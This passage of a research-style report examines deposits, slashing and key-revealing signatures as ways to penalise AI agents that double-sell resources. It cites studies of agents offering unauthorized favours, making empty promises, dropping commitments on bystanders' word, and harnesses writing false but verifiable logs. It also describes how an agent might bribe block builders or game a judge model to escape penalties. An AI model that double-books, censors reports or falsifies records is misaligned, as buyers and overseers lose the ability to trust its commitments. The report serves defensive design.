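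Kannan and Deb think a believable threat of social slashing could replace the automatic kind. It works best for double-signing, because someone who joins the network years later can check the two signatures and see that the penalty was fair. It works badly for censorship, because no signature proves that a validator left out a transaction on purpose. A newcomer therefore can't tell whether the majority punished censors or a minority it disliked.

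A court could also order the culprits to pay, but it would need to know who they are, and many validators are anonymous. Both remedies depend on people deciding to act, so they are mainly a backup that makes it harder for a large group to count on escaping punishment.

### An agent with no vote on the ledger

Chung and Liu-Zhang contrast slashing with ordinary collateral, which the bank seizes without the borrower's help. An AI agent's deposit can work like ordinary collateral. If the cluster agent keeps its deposit on Ethereum but runs no validators, it has no vote on whether a report enters the ledger. It also needs no accomplices to sell the same hour twice, so it doesn't need a sign-up contract. The thresholds of one third, one half and two thirds don't apply to it because they are shares of voting power.

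The agent could still bribe the people who make the blocks. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026), in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, estimate that keeping a typical transaction out of Ethereum cost about €0.10 per slot in late 2025. That comes to about €5,000 a week. Under a planned change, 16 validators per slot would list transactions that the block has to include. Bribing all 16 would cost up to €1.54 per slot, or about €78,000 a week.

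These prices are for a transaction whose sender offers a small tip, and a laboratory that wants to report the agent can offer more. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, model a contest in which an attacker sees the reporter's bid for each block and decides whether to match it. If the reporter has M dollars and needs N messages accepted within T blocks, the attacker can keep the reporter from succeeding only with a budget of at least

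M × (T − N + 1)/N.

Proof of a double sale fits in one message, so N is 1 and the agent must match the bid in every block until its deposit unlocks. A week has about 50,000 blocks, so if the deposit is $100,000, a bid just above $2 makes a week of censorship cost more than the deposit. With a day left, the bid must exceed $14, and with an hour left it must exceed $333. The laboratory therefore benefits from a long withdrawal delay even after it has found the conflict. It also needs a reason to bid, such as a share of the deposit.

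Evidence that takes many messages is much more expensive to protect. Berger and colleagues examine disputes on Arbitrum, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The honest side in a dispute may need to send 60 messages within a week. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, it would need about $12 million, compared with $200,000 if it had to send only one message.

Bribery is also less reliable than in the basic model. About 2% of Ethereum's proposers use default software that selects transactions by fee, which gives the reporter about 1,000 chances a week to get the report included. To keep the report out of one of those blocks, the agent would have to fill the block with transactions that pay higher fees.

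If an agent's owner builds blocks, the owner could leave the report out of them without paying a bribe. According to Spiesberger and Hartenstein, two companies built more than 80% of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025. A company that built a random half of the blocks would have about one chance in a million of building 20 in a row, so without help from others it could delay the report by only a few minutes.

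A majority of validators could reject any block that contained the report. Berger and colleagues say Ethereum's community expects to answer such censorship with a fork within about seven days, which is why large networks built on Ethereum allow about a week for disputes. People would be much less likely to organize a fork over one agent's deposit, but a majority of validators would also have little reason to risk a fork to protect the agent.

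The agent's lack of a vote protects its customers only if somebody else runs the ledger. Suppose ten agents that trade computing time keep their deposits on a shared ledger, and seven of them must approve each entry. Any four can block penalties against themselves by refusing to approve them, just as validators can.

The Tokyo and London attack applies more directly to agents. The laboratory and the studio take the place of the two cities, and the agent can withdraw its deposit before they compare the promises it made them. The attack doesn't require a network failure, because the laboratory and the studio don't know about each other and have no reason to talk.

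Thursday's appointment limits how long the double sale of the cluster can stay hidden, but other double sales have no such date. If an agent sells two companies exclusive rights to the same dataset, neither may ever learn of the other's purchase, so no fixed withdrawal delay is certain to be long enough. The companies would need a shared record of earlier sales to check before the agent could withdraw its deposit.

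## Deposits that conflicting signatures unlock

An agent's deposit can work like ordinary collateral only if the ledger that holds it can recognize a contradiction. Ethereum can run a program that compares two signed promises, but Bitcoin's scripts, the short programs that set the conditions for spending coins, can check signatures only on payments. In 2015, Ruffing and colleagues found a way around this limit. In their scheme, if someone signs two conflicting statements, anyone who holds both can compute the private key to the signer's deposit. A beneficiary named in advance, or else a Bitcoin miner, can then use the key to claim the money.

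Electronic cash systems of the late 1980s similarly revealed a customer's identity to the issuing bank if the customer spent the same digital coin twice. The 2015 scheme reveals a key instead of a name, so it needs no bank and works even if nobody knows who the signer is.

### Accountable assertions

An accountable assertion is a string that a signer attaches to a statement made in a particular context. For the cluster agent, the context could be "this cluster, Thursday, 14:00 to 15:00" and the statement "sold to the laboratory". A scheme for making such assertions consists of four algorithms:

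- Generate produces a public key, a private key, and some extra secret data.
- Assert takes the private key, the extra data, a context and a statement, and produces an assertion.
- Verify takes the public key, the context, the statement and the assertion, and checks whether they match.
- Extract takes two valid assertions of different statements in the same context and computes the private key.

Extract must recover the key from any two conflicting assertions that a cheat can feasibly produce, even if the cheat chose the keys. As long as the signer makes only one statement per context, nobody must be able to find the key, however many assertions they collect. Exposing the key deters cheating only if the key is worth something, so Ruffing and colleagues built their scheme around a valid Bitcoin key.

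### Two equations and one secret

With an ordinary hash, nobody can feasibly find two messages that share a fingerprint. A chameleon hash has a private key that lets its owner find such pairs. The version that Ruffing and colleagues use is

hash = gˣ × Xʳ, where X = g^α.

Here x is the message turned into a number, r is a number the signer can choose, α is the private key, and X is the public key. The number g is public, and the arithmetic takes place in a system where computing g^α from α is easy but recovering α from g^α is infeasible. The hash equals g^(x + αr), so two messages have the same hash whenever x + αr is the same for both.

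Suppose the agent's private key is 7, and it has published the hash g³⁸ for Thursday's hour. To assert a statement represented by the number x, the agent must find an r for which x + 7r = 38. For the promise to the laboratory, x is 24, so r is 2. For the promise to the film studio, x is 3, so r is 5. Each buyer can check its own promise against the published hash without learning 7 or 38.

If c stands for the hidden total, the laboratory knows that 24 + 2α = c. It can't solve this, because it has one equation and two unknowns. The studio knows that 3 + 5α = c. Once they compare promises, c drops out:

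24 + 2α = 3 + 5α, so α = 21/3 = 7.

In general, α = (x₀ − x₁)/(r₁ − r₀). Real keys have up to 78 digits, and the software keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, but the algebra is the same.

One published hash covers one context. To cover more, Ruffing and colleagues arrange chameleon hashes in a tree with 2⁶⁴ positions at the bottom, one per context. The public key includes only a fingerprint of the top. The tree is too large to compute in full, so the agent generates placeholder values from its extra secret data as it needs them. When it makes an assertion, it computes one path from the bottom to the top and uses its private key to make each placeholder match the values below it.

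If the agent later makes a second statement in the same context, it must supply another path from the same position to the same top. The two paths start from different statements and end at the same value, so at some point different inputs must have the same chameleon hash. Those inputs provide the two equations. If the agent showed the studio an altered tree, the inputs with matching hashes would occur higher up.

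An assertion takes up 4,160 bytes. In 2015, a computer with a 2.1 GHz processor took about 9 milliseconds to make an assertion and 4 to check one. *Cryptography for Bitcoin and Friends*, Ruffing's 2019 doctoral thesis, corrected the construction and reduced these times to 3.9 and 1.8 milliseconds on the same type of processor. The thesis also gives a full security proof, but only for assertions. Ruffing is confident that a signer can safely use the same key for assertions and Bitcoin payments, but leaves a formal treatment of the combination to future work.

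### From locked deposit to penalty

A non-equivocation contract combines these assertions with a deposit. For the cluster agent, it would work as follows:

1. The agent creates a Bitcoin key, sets up the assertion scheme around it, and locks a deposit under that key until a time T.
2. Buyers wait until the Bitcoin network has confirmed the deposit.
3. The agent attaches an assertion to every promise. Buyers reject a promise if the assertion is invalid or the deposit has expired.
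4. Each buyer passes its promise and assertion to whoever will collect the penalty.
5. If the collector finds two different statements in one context, it computes the agent's key and claims the deposit.

If the agent never contradicts itself, its key stays secret and it can take the deposit back after the expiry date, T. This date serves as a withdrawal delay, and buyers know it before they deal with the agent. In the example of the double-sold hour, T must be late enough after Thursday for the collector to receive both promises.

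In one version of the contract, the deposit names a beneficiary. Until T, spending the money requires signatures from both the agent and the beneficiary, so a beneficiary who has learned the agent's key can supply both. The agent can withdraw alone only after a safety margin, which gives a last-minute claim time to go through. Ruffing and colleagues allow 10 minutes for the claim to spread, 240 minutes for the network to confirm it, and at least another 120 minutes because miners can misstate the time. Bitcoin produces 24 blocks in 240 minutes on average, and the chance of fewer than six, the usual number for treating a payment as final, is less than one in 260,000.

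The other version names no recipient, and no one can spend the deposit before T. If the agent's key has leaked by then, every miner will try to pay the deposit to itself, and the miner that finds the next block will get it.

An agent that also mines could compete for its own deposit. It could secretly mine a block that returns the money, and sign conflicting promises only if it found that block before T. Ruffing and colleagues defeat this plan by extending the lock by about an hour, since the agent would then have to mine more blocks in secret than the rest of the network finds in that hour. The agent can still join the race when the lock ends. If it controls a fraction f of the mining power, and f is less than half, it keeps its deposit with probability f/(1 − f). To make its expected loss at least p, the deposit d must satisfy

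d ≥ p × (1 − f)/(1 − 2f).

An agent with 25% of the mining power would need a deposit 1.5 times the intended penalty, and one with 40% would need a deposit three times the penalty. With a named beneficiary, the deposit can equal the penalty.

### Logs and buses

Ruffing and colleagues were thinking of online services that show different users different versions of the same record. They cite a Sina Weibo user who complained that the Chinese microblogging site hid his posts from others while still showing them to him. Several storage and collaboration systems already let users detect this by comparing what they have seen. A contract can use the revision number of each new state of the record as the context and a fingerprint of the record as the statement. A company could pay its cloud storage provider a slightly higher fee to be the beneficiary of a deposit. If the provider showed two employees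 different versions of revision 50, the company would receive the deposit.

The version without a beneficiary suits a provider with many customers. An app store could lock up a deposit that it would lose if it sent different users different programs under the same name and version number. After losing the deposit, it would have to fund a new one to keep up with an honest rival, which could reuse its own.

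The second use is offline payments. Suppose a passenger locks up bitcoin to pay for bus rides and sends the bus company a signed transaction for each ride, each one raising the total owed. The company submits only the latest one to the network. This works well if a single till receives every payment, but buses may be offline all day and compare records only at night. A passenger who has spent three units could board two buses and pay each by raising the total from three to four, and the company could collect only one of the fares.

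To prevent this, the passenger carries a balance record with a revision number, signed by the last bus. The next bus issues a random number, and the passenger must assert that number in the context of the current revision. The bus then signs a new record with the next revision number. A passenger who shows the old record to a second bus has to assert a different random number in the same context. That night the company uses the two assertions to compute the passenger's key, takes the fare money and a penalty, and bars the passenger from its buses. Ruffing and colleagues suggest a penalty of at least the price of a day ticket.

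If each buyer supplies a random number for the cluster agent to include in its promise, then promising the same cluster to two buyers always produces contradictory statements. Without the random numbers, the agent could send both buyers the same sentence, "you have exclusive use of this cluster", and comparing the two copies would not reveal that it had promised the cluster twice.

### Double-authentication-preventing signatures

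Poettering and Stebila had proposed a closely related scheme, double-authentication-preventing signatures, in 2014. These also reveal the key of anyone who signs two messages in one context, but they meet two stricter requirements. First, only the signer can produce one, whereas someone who has seen an accountable assertion may be able to adapt it to a related context. Second, a conflict must reveal everything needed to sign, whereas accountable assertions have to reveal only the private key, not the extra secret data.

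Ruffing proves that accountable assertions qualify as such signatures if the signer can make an assertion in any context without extra secret data or a record of earlier assertions. A modified version of the tree scheme meets these conditions. Signing takes 9.9 milliseconds and checking takes 4.6, compared with about 6,700 and 1,500 for the original scheme, and the signatures are about a tenth of the size.

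Bellare, Poettering and Stebila later made signatures of this kind about ten times faster and a hundred times smaller than the tree scheme's. The keys in their scheme use different mathematics from Bitcoin's, so extracting one would not unlock a Bitcoin deposit. A scheme by Derler, Ramacher and Slamanig works with Bitcoin keys and has short signatures, but its public key grows with the number of contexts. It would suit a limited set of contexts, such as each hour of one cluster's time over a month, better than an agent that might promise anything.

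The basic versions of all these signature schemes are guaranteed to leak the full signing secret only if the signer generated the keys honestly. This is a smaller problem for a Bitcoin deposit, because Ruffing's scheme always leaks the part of the secret that unlocks the money.

### Collusion and other weaknesses

A dishonest signer can get the deposit back by colluding with the beneficiary. Conti, Kumar and colleagues (2017) describe a payer doing this in *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin*. If the cluster's owner names a friend as beneficiary, the agent can sell the same hour twice, and the friend can claim the deposit and hand it back. Even an honest beneficiary owes the buyers nothing under the original contract.

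Conti and colleagues report a later design, called fair deposits, that releases compensation only if the victim also signs, so the beneficiary alone can no longer return that money to the cheat. This design probably suits a payment to a known recipient better than it suits an agent that locks up a deposit before it knows who its customers will be.

In the cloud storage and bus examples, the beneficiary has little reason to collude with the agent, because the beneficiary is also the victim. With two unrelated buyers, no choice of beneficiary is safe for both. If the laboratory is the beneficiary, the agent can collude with it to cheat the studio. The version that pays miners doesn't name a beneficiary, but it leaves the buyers uncompensated and requires a larger deposit if the agent mines.

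The contract also works only if both promises reach the same person. If buyers send every promise to the beneficiary, they don't have to find each other, but the beneficiary learns about every sale. Buyers also get no reward for doing this, and a double sale can go undetected if one of them doesn't bother.

Two signatures reveal the agent's key only if their contexts match exactly. An agent that sells the 14:00 to 15:00 slot to one buyer and the 14:30 to 15:30 slot to another has used two contexts, so its key stays secret even though the bookings overlap. The next section covers this problem.

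If the agent keeps other coins under the same key as its deposit, anyone who computes the leaked key can take those coins too, so the agent should create a separate key for each deposit.

The penalty is also all or nothing, because the key unlocks the whole deposit. An agent that double-books one hour because of a software fault loses as much as one that sells the hour to fifty buyers. After the second sale, further sales add nothing to the penalty, so a cheat has a reason to make as many as possible before anyone notices. The two conflicting assertions prove only that someone with the agent's secrets made both statements. Ruffing and colleagues treat them as proof of misbehaviour, and argue that a miner who hesitates to profit from a key that may have leaked through carelessness can therefore claim the money in good conscience.

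Several of these weaknesses come from revealing the agent's key as the penalty. This is unnecessary on Ethereum, where, as Ruffing notes, a program can hold the deposit and release it when someone submits two conflicting messages with ordinary signatures. The program could take part of the deposit, pay the victims, and leave the key secret.

### Babylon's one-time signatures

Key extraction reached large-scale use through Babylon, a system in which bitcoin holders stake their coins to secure other proof-of-stake networks. Dong and colleagues, whose extra round of signing appeared in an earlier section, use what they call extractable one-time signatures to produce accountable assertions. These are a variant of Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin already supports. A Schnorr signature contains the number

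s = k + eα,

where α is the private key, k is a secret random number called a nonce, and e is a hash that depends on the message. Signers normally choose a new nonce for every signature. In Babylon, validators called finality providers must commit in advance to one nonce for each block height. A provider that signs two blocks at the same height therefore uses the same k twice, and subtracting one signature from the other gives

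α = (s₁ − s₂)/(e₁ − e₂).

Bitcoin users had already exposed their private keys by accidentally reusing nonces. Conti and colleagues cite an inspection of the blockchain that found 158 public keys with reused nonces. Babylon's designers deliberately used this kind of key exposure as a penalty.

A Schnorr signature is 64 bytes, 1/65 the size of an assertion from the 2015 scheme, but the signer has to publish a value in advance for every context. An agent selling time on a cluster by the hour would have to publish 8,760 values to cover a year, or about 290 kilobytes. An agent could not use this method if its promises could not be listed in advance.

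The stake belongs to bitcoin holders who delegate it to a provider. *Cryptography*, part of an audit of Babylon by the security company Zellic, explains how the system limits their losses. Before the stake counts, its owner and a committee sign a transaction that would burn 10% of the coins and return the rest to the owner. The committee's members encrypt their signatures so that only the provider's private key can unlock them. If the provider double-signs, anyone can compute that key, decrypt the signatures, and submit the transaction. The committee is necessary because Bitcoin's scripts cannot themselves require a payment to burn a fixed share of the coins.

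This design avoids several weaknesses of the 2015 contract. The penalty is a fraction of the stake, and the coins are burned, so no beneficiary can return them to the offender. A thief who gets the provider's key can't take the rest of the stake, because the owner's own key still protects it. But the network has to trust the committee. Owners who want their coins back early need its signatures on a transaction that starts a wait of 101 blocks, about 17 hours. A dishonest committee could help an owner skip that wait and escape the penalty.

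When someone submits a transaction to slash one of a provider's delegators, observers can compute the provider's key from the decrypted signature. Zellic's *Transaction generation and signing* explains that anyone can then slash all of the provider's other delegators. The auditors also found that the software could mistakenly reuse a nonce when a committee member signed the same message for two different providers, which can expose the committee member's key.

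Babylon planned to launch its main network without slashing and add it in a later phase, according to Blockworks' *Babylon and Cubist collaborate to make staking bitcoin safer*. The article also describes a key manager from the company Cubist, with a policy that protects providers from signing twice at the same block height.

CoinLab's *Babylon co-founder proposes ending Bitcoin staking in 2026* (2026) reports that Fisher Yu proposed on November 17, 2026 to close Babylon's staking programme by the end of the year. The active stake then fell from 41,605 bitcoin on November 25 to 5,401 in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Babylon’s Active Bitcoin (BTC) Stake Falls to 5,401* (2026). Yu wants to move engineers to another product that would let people borrow against their bitcoin. Neither report attributes the decline to a fault in the penalty or mentions a provider losing stake for double-signing.

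## Which commitments of AI agents can be checked for conflict

A program on Ethereum can hold an agent's deposit and apply almost any conflict rule its designers can write down. It is harder to write a rule that fits what agents actually promise. The double sale of the cluster hour is the easiest case, because two short messages are enough to show the contradiction.

### A record for the cluster hour

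In that sale, the context consists of the agent's key, the cluster and the hour, and the statement is the name of the buyer. The agent might sign these two records:

| Field | Laboratory's copy | Film studio's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's public key | K1 | K1 |
| Type of promise | exclusive use, version 1 | exclusive use, version 1 |
| Cluster | C-17 | C-17 |
| Start | Dec 10, 2026, 14:00 UTC | Dec 10, 2026, 14:00 UTC |
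| End | Dec 10, 2026, 15:00 UTC | Dec 10, 2026, 15:00 UTC |
| Buyer's public key | L1 | F1 |
| Price | $400 | $650 |
| Agent's signature | valid | valid |

The program checks them in three steps:

1. It verifies both signatures against the agent's public key.
2. It confirms that the type of promise, cluster, start and end are the same.
3. It confirms that the buyers differ.

The records pass all three steps, so the agent loses its deposit. The program doesn't compare prices, because changing the price doesn't sell the hour twice. If the agent sends the laboratory a corrected promise at $350, both promises name the same buyer and the agent keeps its deposit. Naming the buyer also closes the loophole that the Bitcoin scheme needed random numbers to close, because promises to two different buyers can no longer be identical. Each buyer only has to reject a promise that names somebody else.

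Ordinary activity logs may lack the fields needed to check whether two commitments conflict. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard from September 2026 on agents' identities and permissions. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so two entries could both record a sale without showing who bought what.

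### Overlapping bookings

Suppose the laboratory books 14:00 to 16:00 and the studio books 15:00 to 17:00. The start and end times differ, so the program finds no shared context, although both buyers expect the cluster between 15:00 and 16:00. The rule has to compare the times, much as Ethereum's rule on surround votes compares epochs. Two bookings overlap if

start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁.

In this case 14:00 is before 17:00 and 15:00 is before 16:00, so the bookings conflict. Bookings for 14:00 to 15:00 and 15:00 to 16:00 don't conflict, because 15:00 is not before 15:00.

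A scheme that reveals the agent's key can't use this test, because the scheme works only when the contexts are identical. The agent could instead divide time into fixed one-hour slots and sign a separate assertion for each. Both buyers would then hold an assertion for 15:00 to 16:00, and the two assertions together would reveal the key. A week's booking would take 168 assertions, and nobody could book half an hour unless the agent used shorter slots.

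An honest agent also has to keep more records than a validator, which votes in chronological order. An agent may sell a booking for Friday before one for Thursday, so it has to store every booking that hasn't ended.

### Twelve processors out of ten

Now suppose the cluster has ten identical processors, and the agent promises three of them for Thursday's hour to each of four buyers. It has promised twelve processors, but no two promises contradict each other, and any three add up to only nine. Someone has to collect all four, and also prove that the cluster has ten processors rather than twelve. The agent could sign a statement of its capacity in advance. It would then lose its deposit if anyone produced separate promises for the same cluster and hour for which

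quantity₁ + quantity₂ + … > signed capacity.

Larger sets of evidence are harder to assemble. If each buyer independently has a 90% chance of reporting the promise it received, there is an 81% chance that both buyers in a double sale will report, but only a 66% chance that all four buyers will report when proving a conflict takes four promises.

Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, address a similar problem in a proposed system for booking hotel rooms. In their example, an airline's agent needs 300 rooms after a flight disruption and negotiates with three competing hotels. A hotel's software may confirm a booking only if

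rooms already allocated + rooms requested ≤ rooms available.

The hotel checks this against its own records before signing. Its customers can't repeat the check, and a signed confirmation doesn't prove that the rooms exist. The parties also have commercial reasons to keep their deals private. Each hotel sees only its own deal, because a hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price.

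The cluster agent could number its processors, as airlines number seats, so that no one has to add up its promises to prove a conflict. If every promise lists the processors it covers, four promises of three must either reuse a number or include one above ten. Two buyers promised the same processor can prove the conflict by comparing their promises, and a buyer promised processor 11 needs only that promise and the agent's capacity statement. But the agent then can't move a buyer to another processor after a breakdown unless the buyer agrees to exchange the promise.

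### "I will give you priority"

If an agent promises two buyers "priority" without naming a resource, a time or a competing buyer, the buyers can't show that the promises conflict, because there may be enough capacity for both.

Agents make vague offers like this without being asked. In *Trilemma* (2026), which tested agents acting for different employees, 31 of 180 agents offered another agent a favour that no employee had authorized, such as a review or "I owe you one". Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

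Somebody has to interpret such a promise before deciding whether the agent broke it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a rubric to judge whether agents negotiating over resources abandoned their agreements. Under the rubric, "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts as a commitment, but "I might take wood" usually doesn't. To count, a statement has to be strong and specific enough for the other agent to plan around it. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a statement meets that standard, and slashing was designed to work without a judge.

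*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent act only if it first supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action respects its contract. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. A program can check by arithmetic that the agent commits no more than €2,000. The contract also requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, so the parties agree at signing on the AI model and prompt that will produce the ratings. The system records each rating and returns the same one for any later query about the same hotel and evidence.

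The parties could appoint a model to judge "priority" in the same way. Its verdicts would be repeatable but not necessarily fair. An agent that knew the model and the prompt could also try different wordings until it found a promise the model would let it break.

It may be simpler to replace "priority" with a promise a program can check, such as first place in Thursday's numbered queue. The context would be the queue and the place, so promising first place to two buyers would be equivocation. The buyer would get less than "priority" might have meant, since the promise wouldn't cover Friday.

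The program also can't catch a clear but false promise if no other signed promise contradicts it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise actions they can't perform, such as telling a user "A colleague will call you back" when they can't delegate the call.

### Agreeing on the context

Validators can't be vague about what they are committing to because the protocol defines the context of every message. Ethereum numbers its slots and epochs, so a validator that casts two conflicting votes for epoch 15 can't avoid the penalty by describing the epoch in different words.

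Agents would need agreed schemas, which are published lists of the fields each type of promise must contain and the rules for filling them in. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, a hotel offer includes the parties, quantities, units, currency, price, extra charges, cancellation terms and deadline for a decision. If an offer contains a term that the schema doesn't define, the buyer's software prevents the agent from accepting the offer on its own authority.

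A dishonest agent could hide a conflict behind ambiguous terms. It could sell the same hours on one machine to a laboratory and a studio, calling the machine "C-17" in one commitment and "the Frankfurt cluster" in the other. It could also state the hours in London time to one buyer and in Paris time to the other. A schema can require UTC and an identifier from a public registry, but signatures can't show whether the owner has registered one machine twice. Somebody has to check that, though only once per machine rather than in every dispute.

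The owner could also run two agents with separate keys and have each sell the hour once. Neither would have equivocated, because the context includes the agent's key. To prevent this, the registry would have to list the one key that may sign sales of time on each cluster, and buyers would have to reject promises signed with any other key.

Each new type of promise requires more rules. The laboratory's exclusive hour conflicts with a promise to let an engineer shut the cluster down at 14:00, but the two promises follow different schemas. With ten types of promise, designers would have to consider 55 pairs, including each type paired with itself. Ethereum needs only three offences because its validators sign few kinds of message.

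### When the buyer cancels

Suppose the laboratory cancels on Wednesday and the agent sells the hour to the film studio. The agent has now signed two promises for the same hour and would lose its deposit under the simple rule, although it has done nothing wrong. The rule has to treat the laboratory's promise as closed, but only if the laboratory really released the agent from it.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by four parts: the agent, the person the agent owes, the action, and the condition that triggers the action. By default, only the person owed, not a manager, can release the agent from the commitment, though that person or the operator's policy can authorize someone else to do so.

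Six models were tested in a simulated office chat. In each episode, the agent had promised a colleague to do something later, such as book a room, and in most episodes somebody then tried to cancel the task. The table shows how often each model made a mistake when its instructions didn't specify who could cancel.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Dropped it, without asking, on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Carried it out after the person owed cancelled directly |
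|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

For an agent with a deposit, wrongly dropping a promise is more dangerous than keeping one that the laboratory has cancelled, because the agent may then sell the same hour again. Keeping a cancelled promise only leaves the cluster idle.

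GPT-6.1 Sol dropped its promises 28% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when a colleague cancelled the task outright. When a colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, it usually checked with the person it had made the promise to. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel tasks reduced the overall rate to 1%.

Five of the six models also let bystanders revive a cancelled promise. When the person owed had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, these models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of cases. If the cluster agent did this after reselling the hour to the studio, it could sign a new promise to the laboratory that conflicts with its promise to the studio.

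A program can check a release without relying on a model's reading of a chat:

1. The agent's first promise for an hour is revision 1.
2. If the laboratory cancels, it signs a release that identifies that exact promise.
3. The agent can then sell the hour to the studio as revision 2, with the laboratory's promise and release attached.
4. The studio rejects revision 2 if the release is missing or invalid.
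5. Two promises to different buyers conflict only if the cluster, hour and revision all match.

An agent might invent a buyer and forge a release from it. But the invented sale would also be revision 1, so it would conflict with the laboratory's promise as soon as the studio and the laboratory compared records.

Eberhardt and Habiba allow each revision of a deal only one final outcome, confirmation or closure. A buyer that has heard nothing by the deadline is not released from the deal and must keep its money reserved, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet.

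### What the agent's log leaves out

The laboratory may want to know before Thursday whether the agent has sold its hour to anyone else. The agent could show the laboratory a signed log of its sales, but that wouldn't prove the log was complete.

Zhao's example of the problem is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can disprove the claim by finding one delivered email with no approval in the complete record of approvals, even if other records are missing. But to support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email.

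Applied to the cluster, the proof would compare two possible histories. In one, the agent made only the sales in its log. In the other, it made an extra sale and didn't log it. The log is identical in both, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which history is true. Signatures protect the entries the agent wrote, but they can't reveal a sale it never logged.

The unapproved email is harder to prove than a double sale because the auditor has to show that an approval is missing, which requires knowing that the record of approvals is complete. Two conflicting promises are enough to prove a double sale, and they remain enough if the agent must attach the first buyer's release to any later promise. If the rule instead excused any agent whose first buyer had cancelled, the accuser would have to prove that no release existed, or the agent would need time to produce one. Tendermint's developers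 abandoned a similar waiting period for amnesia attacks.

Zhao cites an experiment showing that a sealed log can be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered aider, a program that runs a coding agent and records what it does. In 14 runs the program left the model's reply out of its log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log was a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes are easy to detect. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the program had written the false log from the start. A second log, kept outside the program, exposed all 28 alterations.

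Logs can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, the log of another coding program, SWE-agent, omitted tool calls that the model had made, although the researchers hadn't altered the program. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

The cluster's buyers could rely on a register run by someone other than the agent. If they accepted only promises listed there, the laboratory could check what had been promised for its hour before paying, and anyone could add up the processors sold. The register's operator might show the two buyers different versions, but it could put up a deposit that it would lose for doing so, as in the cloud storage example. A public register would also reveal who was buying what, and competing customers may not accept that.

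### Copies, restarts and rollbacks

Many contradictions would probably be accidental, as many are on Ethereum. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a single agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous copies, all presenting the same credential. Without a shared calendar, the copies could contradict each other the way Ankr's two installations did.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself is one agent or seventeen. Slashing does not need an answer, because a signature identifies a key, not the copy that used it, so all copies that share a key are bound by each other's promises. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) treats this as one of several possible arrangements. In its simulation of 16 providers and 16 exact copies, the copies perform identically under three sets of rules that assign duties differently. A task assigned to an agent's whole lineage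 creates one duty that all the copies share.

Giving each copy of an agent its own key would prevent accidental slashing but would also hide real double sales, because the promises would no longer share a context. The owner could avoid both problems by authorizing each key for different hours, so that one copy sells mornings and another afternoons.

A single agent can also contradict itself after a crash. If it sells an hour on its calendar at 10:05, crashes, and resumes from a snapshot of its state saved at 10:00, the calendar shows the hour as free and the agent may sell it again. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an action on an outside service takes effect exactly once. The problem has received little attention, and only 27 of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) include any way to roll an agent back.

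An agent restored after a crash may repeat a request with a new reference number, so the recipient takes it for a different request. The conflict rule should therefore ignore reference numbers. If it compared whole messages, as Ethereum's double-vote rule does, an agent that repeated its promise to a laboratory with a new reference number would lose its deposit without having double-booked anyone.

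*ACRFence* describes a dishonest payee who deliberately causes a crash to get paid twice. If buyers received part of a slashed deposit, a buyer could have a similar reason to disrupt an honest agent.

A local signing record would prevent most of these accidents if ordinary software, rather than the AI model, controlled both the key and the calendar. The software would check that the hour was free and record the booking before releasing the signature. Eberhardt and Habiba make the check and the update one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both book the same hour. They also keep signing and accounting outside any snapshot an operator might restore. Their system is still a proposal, but when they removed the inventory check from a small model of it, hotels could promise more rooms than they had. If the cluster's signing software went offline, the agent would lose sales but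 not its deposit.

The signing software shouldn't rely on the model to decide which promises are closed. Wei and colleagues gave five models a ledger for tracking their own promises. Without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models recorded a release in 42% to 85% of cases when the person giving it had no right to. With the policy, GPT-6 Luna stopped making this mistake, but Llama still made it 68% of the time. The signing software can avoid this mistake by requiring the laboratory's signature.

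This protection fails if the operator starts a second signer with the same key and an empty calendar. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that only one authorized successor should resume as the agent, even if another copy has the same memories. Enforcing this would require telling the copies apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identifiers for individual AI instances as still at an early stage. Special hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, which *AI Identity* says makes copying more expensive.

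### Room for discretion

An agent may also have good reasons to sign conflicting promises. If each buyer has a 10% chance of not turning up, an agent that promises ten processors to eleven buyers has a 69% chance of being able to serve everyone who arrives, and it makes better use of the cluster. Or a hospital might urgently need an hour at the laboratory that the agent has already promised to someone else.

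Alston and colleagues argue that rules written in advance can't anticipate every situation, so agents that act under uncertainty need some discretion. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used good judgment. Their example is an agent that finds a very profitable bet on falling prices that would damage its principal's other investments. They still expect agents to need automated penalties, but want those penalties to leave enough room for judgment.

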